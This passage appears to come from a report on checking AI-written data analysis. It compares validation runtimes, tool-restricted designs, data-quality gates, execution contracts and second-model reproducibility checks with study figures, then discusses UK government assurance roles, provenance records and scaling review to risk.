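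| Wrong transformation | 12.4% | 3.7% |
| All other silent errors | 11.8% | 8.8% |

The runtime delivered 60 more answers than DS-STAR and still made fewer silent errors, so its lower error count did not come from refusing to answer more often. On the 104 KramaBench questions, it cost $1.16 in total and took an average of 89 seconds per question, compared with $3.47 and 307 seconds for DS-STAR.

When the researchers turned validation off, silent errors rose from 289 to 377. This removed warnings and automatic repairs as well as rejections, so the 88 extra errors can't be attributed to the loss of rejections alone. When they instead removed the initial search through the data, silent errors rose to 409, slightly more than DS-STAR made. Giving the agent the relevant data at the start therefore mattered at least as much as checking its queries.

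Transformation errors fell from about 120 to 38, but selection errors fell only from about 171 to 161. The runtime can catch a join without a key because it has recorded the sizes of the two tables. But when a query uses the wrong year's file, the file and its columns exist and the filter values are in it. The query conflicts only with what the manager meant, which the runtime has no record of. Yan and colleagues deliberately left interpreting the question to the model.

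As in the audit, the researchers sorted the errors themselves. On questions about financial data, the runtime answered 80.6% of the easy ones correctly, compared with 86.1% for DS-STAR, and 47.1% of the hard ones, compared with 22.8%.

### Limiting the model to tested tools

A stricter design has the language model choose from tested tools instead of writing analysis code. Tian Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?*, describe ESFlow, a system of this kind for analysing the output of a climate model. The language model reads a catalogue of the tools and lists which ones to run, in what order and with what settings. Ordinary software then carries out the list.

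They gave seven tasks on rivers and rainfall to six language models, for a total of 168 runs with ESFlow and 168 in which the models wrote their own Python. These are the results at the first attempt:

| Outcome | ESFlow | Free Python code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 137 | 9 |
| Silent failure | 8 | 27 |
| Crash or obvious failure | 23 | 132 |

The models then had up to three chances to repair Python code that had crashed. After the repairs, 61 more programs ran to the end, but 39 of them gave wrong results that looked right. This raised the number of silent failures from 27 to 66, or about 40% of the runs, while the success rate stayed at about 5%. Repairing code until it runs can therefore replace obvious crashes with wrong results that are easy to miss.

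An anonymous referee for the journal questioned the comparison. A result counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, so tiny rounding differences or equally valid methods might have counted as silent failures. It was also unclear whether the models writing Python could use the same tested tools. If they couldn't, the gap may come more from good tools than from restricting the model. And if the reference results came from the same tools, the comparison would miss any fault in them. These are good objections to the size of the gap, but they don't remove the practical lesson that a model does better when it can call tested functions.

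Tested tools still accept wrong settings. The referee mentions a selection error in which a run used two years of data instead of five. The design also works only for analyses that already have tools, so it suits a monthly report better than a new question.

### Blocking bad data before an action

A correct calculation can also use a bad value. Besanson gave agents a stock-ordering task in which the best quantity depended on the unit price, and some prices were out of date. An old price is still a well-formed number, and the agents did not see its date, which was in a separate record.

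Besanson tested four Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Fable 5, whose prices differ about fifteenfold. Faults of this kind led to materially wrong orders in 60% of cases with the cheapest model and 62% with the most expensive, and none of the models flagged a problem. A check that read the dates caught all 100 outdated prices, but a second reader that saw only the same values as the agent caught none.

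When the gate finds a bad value, it can block the order, refer it to a person or substitute an approved value. If a share ε of the data is faulty, and at most a share ρ of the faults lead to a wrong order, the rate of wrong orders is at most

ερ(1 − ds)

where d is the share of faults the gate detects and s the share of those it replaces correctly. Suppose 10% of prices are faulty and 60% of those cause a wrong order. Without a gate, 6% of orders are wrong. If the gate detects 90% of the faults and replaces 90% of those correctly, the rate falls to 0.06 × 0.19, or about 1.1%. If no rule covers a fault, d is zero and the gate does nothing.

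The gate's rules missed several kinds of defect, including changes of unit, which caused 83% of the avoidable loss. Overall, the gate saved none of the money lost to bad data, but with unit changes excluded, it recovered 62% of the loss. Counting the kinds of error a system catches can therefore be misleading if the ones it misses are the expensive ones.

The better models failed, but they had no date to show them that a price was 120 days old. They might do much better with one, so the experiment also supports simply passing the date along. Both solutions need the dates to be right. Besanson tested only one kind of decision, with planted faults and models from one company.

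### Auditing the record of a computation

Dutta and Moharir propose that an agent write down its plan in a fixed form, called an execution contract, before it runs a query. For the manager's question, a contract might look like this:

```
question:  region with the highest sales per paying customer
records:   orders dated 1 to 31 March, paid accounts only
join:      orders.customer = customers.customer
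measure:   sum of amount / number of different customers
group by:  region
```

A program can compare the contract with the query and stop the agent if, for instance, the query has no date filter. The manager can also read the contract's five lines without knowing SQL and object if "paid accounts" is the wrong group. This makes the contract one of the few safeguards against wrong selection.

Dutta and Moharir say an agent's record of its work has trace integrity only if it states the computation explicitly, runs, refers to real tables and columns, and uses the operations the question calls for. The record must also give the same result when rerun, support the final answer and be open to inspection. They tested part of this definition with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 database questions.

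| What the model wrote | Right answers | Right answers with an invalid computation |
|---|---|---|
| Only the query | 20 | 11 (55%) |
| A summary of the steps, then the query | 22 | 13 (59%) |
| A contract, then the query | 24 | 11 (46%) |

The samples are too small to show that contracts help. The true figure behind the reported 46%, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 67%. The checking program also rejected some queries because it could not confirm that they were equivalent to the reference, so the true shares may be lower.

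The checker compared each query with a known correct one, which an office would not have. Without a correct query to compare against, a program can confirm that the query follows the contract but not that the contract answers the question. So far this work has measured errors but has not shown that an audit prevents them.

### When does a second model share the first one's blind spots?

A second model can repeat the analysis. Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *An Analyst-Inspector Framework for Evaluating Reproducibility of LLMs in Data Science*, tested a method that later versions of the paper call AIRepr. One model, the analyst, describes its steps in words and provides code and a conclusion. Another, the inspector, sees the written steps but not the code, and writes new code from them. If the two results differ, the analyst revises its work. Once they agree, a person reviews the written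 steps.

The researchers tested this on 1,032 questions with five models from 2024 and early 2025. Answers that the inspector could reproduce were correct more often. When the analyst redid an answer after a failed inspection, accuracy rose by 4.15% on average.

Agreement was still weak evidence of correctness on hard questions. On the hardest of the three sets, OpenAI's o3-mini produced reproducible answers to 71.6% of the questions, but no model got more than 35.6% right, so at least half of its reproducible answers must have been wrong. The check also flagged correct answers. On the easiest set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered about 81% of the questions correctly, but the inspector could reproduce at most 53.5%.

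The inspector follows the analyst's plan, so it repeats any mistake in the plan. If the written steps use the calendar quarter when the firm means its fiscal quarter, both models get the same wrong figure. Zeng and colleagues keep a person in the process because both models can be wrong in consistent ways.

A second model also helps little if it lacks the same information as the first, as with the outdated prices, or if both tend to write the same obvious code, as in the six clinical runs with the same faulty filter. It is more useful if it gets the original question without the first model's plan, uses a different data source and comes from another company. Even then, both models may misread a vague question in the same way.

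Asking a model to plan for possible problems before it starts may work better than asking it to criticise its answer. In *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, Chen and Arifuzzaman tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on data with hidden hazards, such as unconverted units and missing sources. When its instructions made it plan for hazards, the share of hazards it mentioned rose from about 74% to 90%. Having it criticise and redo its own work accounted for only about 6% of the gain. The scoring program looked for keywords, so a model could get credit for naming a hazard without handling it correctly.

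The table shows what each design would probably do with the same selection error, an April order that counts towards the manager's March figure.

| Design | What would happen |
|---|---|
| RADAR runtime | The query runs, because the April order is a real row in the right file |
| Tested tools | The tool adds up whatever dates the model enters |
| Data-quality gate | The order passes, because it is complete and up to date |
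| Execution contract | A program stops the query if the contract says March, and a reader may notice if it gives no dates |
| Second model working from the written steps | The results differ if the steps say March, but agree if the steps leave out the date |

### Who can hold back a result?

Software cannot confirm what the manager meant, so somebody has to be responsible for releasing the figure. *The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025), the British government's guide to checking analysis, divides this responsibility among four roles.

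| Role | Job | How this person can stop a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioner | Asks for the analysis and agrees the approach | Refuses to accept it as fit for purpose |
| Analyst | Does the work and checks it | Corrects it before handing it over |
| Assurer | Reviews those checks and adds more | Sends it back with the errors found |
| Approver | Examines the evidence from the analyst and the assurer | Withholds approval |

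One person may take several roles in a quick piece of work, but the analyst and the assurer must always be different people. Each role also needs one person accountable for it, even if a team does the work.

The guide does not explain how to fill these roles when an AI agent writes the code. Presumably the analyst is the person who gave the agent the task, since an agent cannot be accountable. On that reading, someone who asks an agent for a figure and then reads through its code has done the analyst's checks, and another person still has to do the assurer's. The rule also applies to people who are not professional analysts, such as an official who gets a figure from a chatbot, because the British government's *Quality assurance maturity model* (2025) covers all government analysis, whoever does it.

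The AQuA Book treats AI models as "black boxes", meaning that nobody can easily see how they reach a result. It calls for subject experts to validate the output, automatic tests for unexpected behaviour and regular reviews. People can read, test and rerun a script that a model has written, so the script is not itself a black box. The guide's ordinary advice on code applies to it, including version control and review by colleagues. The black-box advice matters more when the model makes the judgements itself, as in the Veterans Affairs contract reviews.

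More specific guidance is still being developed. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *State of the Statistical System 2026* reports that AI use in British official statistics still appears limited, and recommends that the National Statistician's Office set out how existing standards apply to AI. Senior statisticians formed a group in early 2026 to find and fill gaps in the guidance, according to the Government Analysis Function's *Supporting the adoption of AI in government statistics*. The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) advises committees that oversee AI projects in public bodies generally.

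Separate roles do not guarantee a correct result. The Department for Education made an error in England's school funding allocations for 2024–25, and its quality assurance process did not detect it. A person also cannot practically approve every result from an agent that orders stock all day, so a person has to approve the limits in advance, such as the largest order the agent may place and the faults that must stop it.

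### What should travel with a number?

A figure often loses its context before it reaches the person who uses it. The OECD's *Protecting data quality in the AI era of official statistics* (2026) warns that when people get statistics through chatbots, the reference period, revision footnotes or notes on method can disappear. Without them, a reader can't judge whether the figure answers the question.

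The AQuA Book lists documents that should accompany an analysis. They include logs of the data, assumptions and decisions, the results of tests, a description of what the analysis can't be used for, and an assurance statement, which briefly describes the checks and known limits. For a single figure, most of this fits into a few lines. Here is a possible record for the answer to the manager's question:

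| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | North America, $800 per paying customer |
| Definition | Sales divided by the number of different customers with paid accounts |
| Period | Orders dated 1 to 31 March |
| Records | 8 loaded, 5 used; left out 1 from April, 1 from a trial account and 1 without a price |
| Decisions | Treated 9999 as a missing price; matched customer c6 to C6 |
| Checks | Row counts add up; compared sales with billing records |
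| Sources | Names and dates of both files, version of the script |
| Limits | One month and four customers, so no guide to long-term differences between regions |
| Responsible | Names of the analyst, assurer and approver |

The software should fill in the row counts and file versions itself, because a model that writes them from memory could make them up. The decisions line is the most useful part for catching selection errors, since it shows choices that aren't visible in the final number. Some analyses also need an expiry date, after which nobody should use them without a review.

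Context helps the agent as well as the reader. In *Trusting your LLM*, Dotter and Shao (2026) tested models on 35 questions about US survey data and found that clear descriptions of the data were critical to reliable results. But detailed records can expose private information, so Dutta and Moharir recommend limiting who can see them and how long an organisation keeps them.

### How much checking is enough?

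Careful checking costs money, so the effort should depend on the harm an error could do. Suppose a report has a 2% chance of being wrong, and a review would catch 60% of errors, about the average when people look for planted mistakes in spreadsheets. The expected saving is

0.02 × 0.60 × cost of an error

The review saves $12,000 on average if an error would cost $1 million, but only $120 if it would cost $10,000. In the second case, a quick look by a colleague makes more sense.

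The AQuA Book also judges risk by the likelihood of an error and its effect. An analyst can rarely change the effect, so checks mainly reduce the likelihood. The guide requires some independent checking of every analysis, but asks for more if the method is new or complex, if the decision rests on that analysis alone or if the public would feel the effects. If the risk is still high after extra checks, the organisation should consider stopping the work. If the work has to go ahead, the commissioner should fully understand the risk.

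Work that serves many purposes may need more checking than any single purpose would justify. This applies to AI-written templates, where one fault can reach a thousand reports. For repeated runs of the same analysis, the guide advises concentrating on version control and on each run's data and settings.

These principles suggest rules like the following for AI-written analysis. The last column reflects the earlier cases, in which errors did more harm when nobody could reverse the decision.

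| Output | Check before release | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A rough figure for an internal discussion | A colleague reads the definition and compares the total with a known one | People can correct it later |
| A monthly report from a tested script | Automatic checks on each new file, and a full review whenever the script changes | The code is the same but the data are new |
| A tax rate, a payment or a cancelled contract | Someone else recalculates it from the original data, and a named person approves it | It may be impossible to undo |
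| An urgent list, such as infected people to call | Release it at once with a warning, and continue checking | Delay does harm too |

If there is too little time for adequate checking, the assurance statement should record that. Best Practice and Impact's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide for government analysts, points out that people who keep such records can also use them to resist unrealistic deadlines.

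An organisation that produces many AI-written analyses could also check a random sample of the less important ones to estimate how often they are wrong. The British tax authority, HMRC, has a small team that independently reviews analysis from across the department, including a sample of its most important models.

The US Census Bureau uses language models to sort written survey answers into categories, which saves staff from coding about 500,000 cases a year by hand. According to the National Academies' *Federal statistics enters the age of AI carefully*, agencies that do this need to know where the errors concentrate and how they affect published figures. An error rate of 2% spread evenly over all occupations might barely change a table of jobs. The same errors in one small occupation could make its figure useless, so human reviewers should first check the occupations where errors concentrate.
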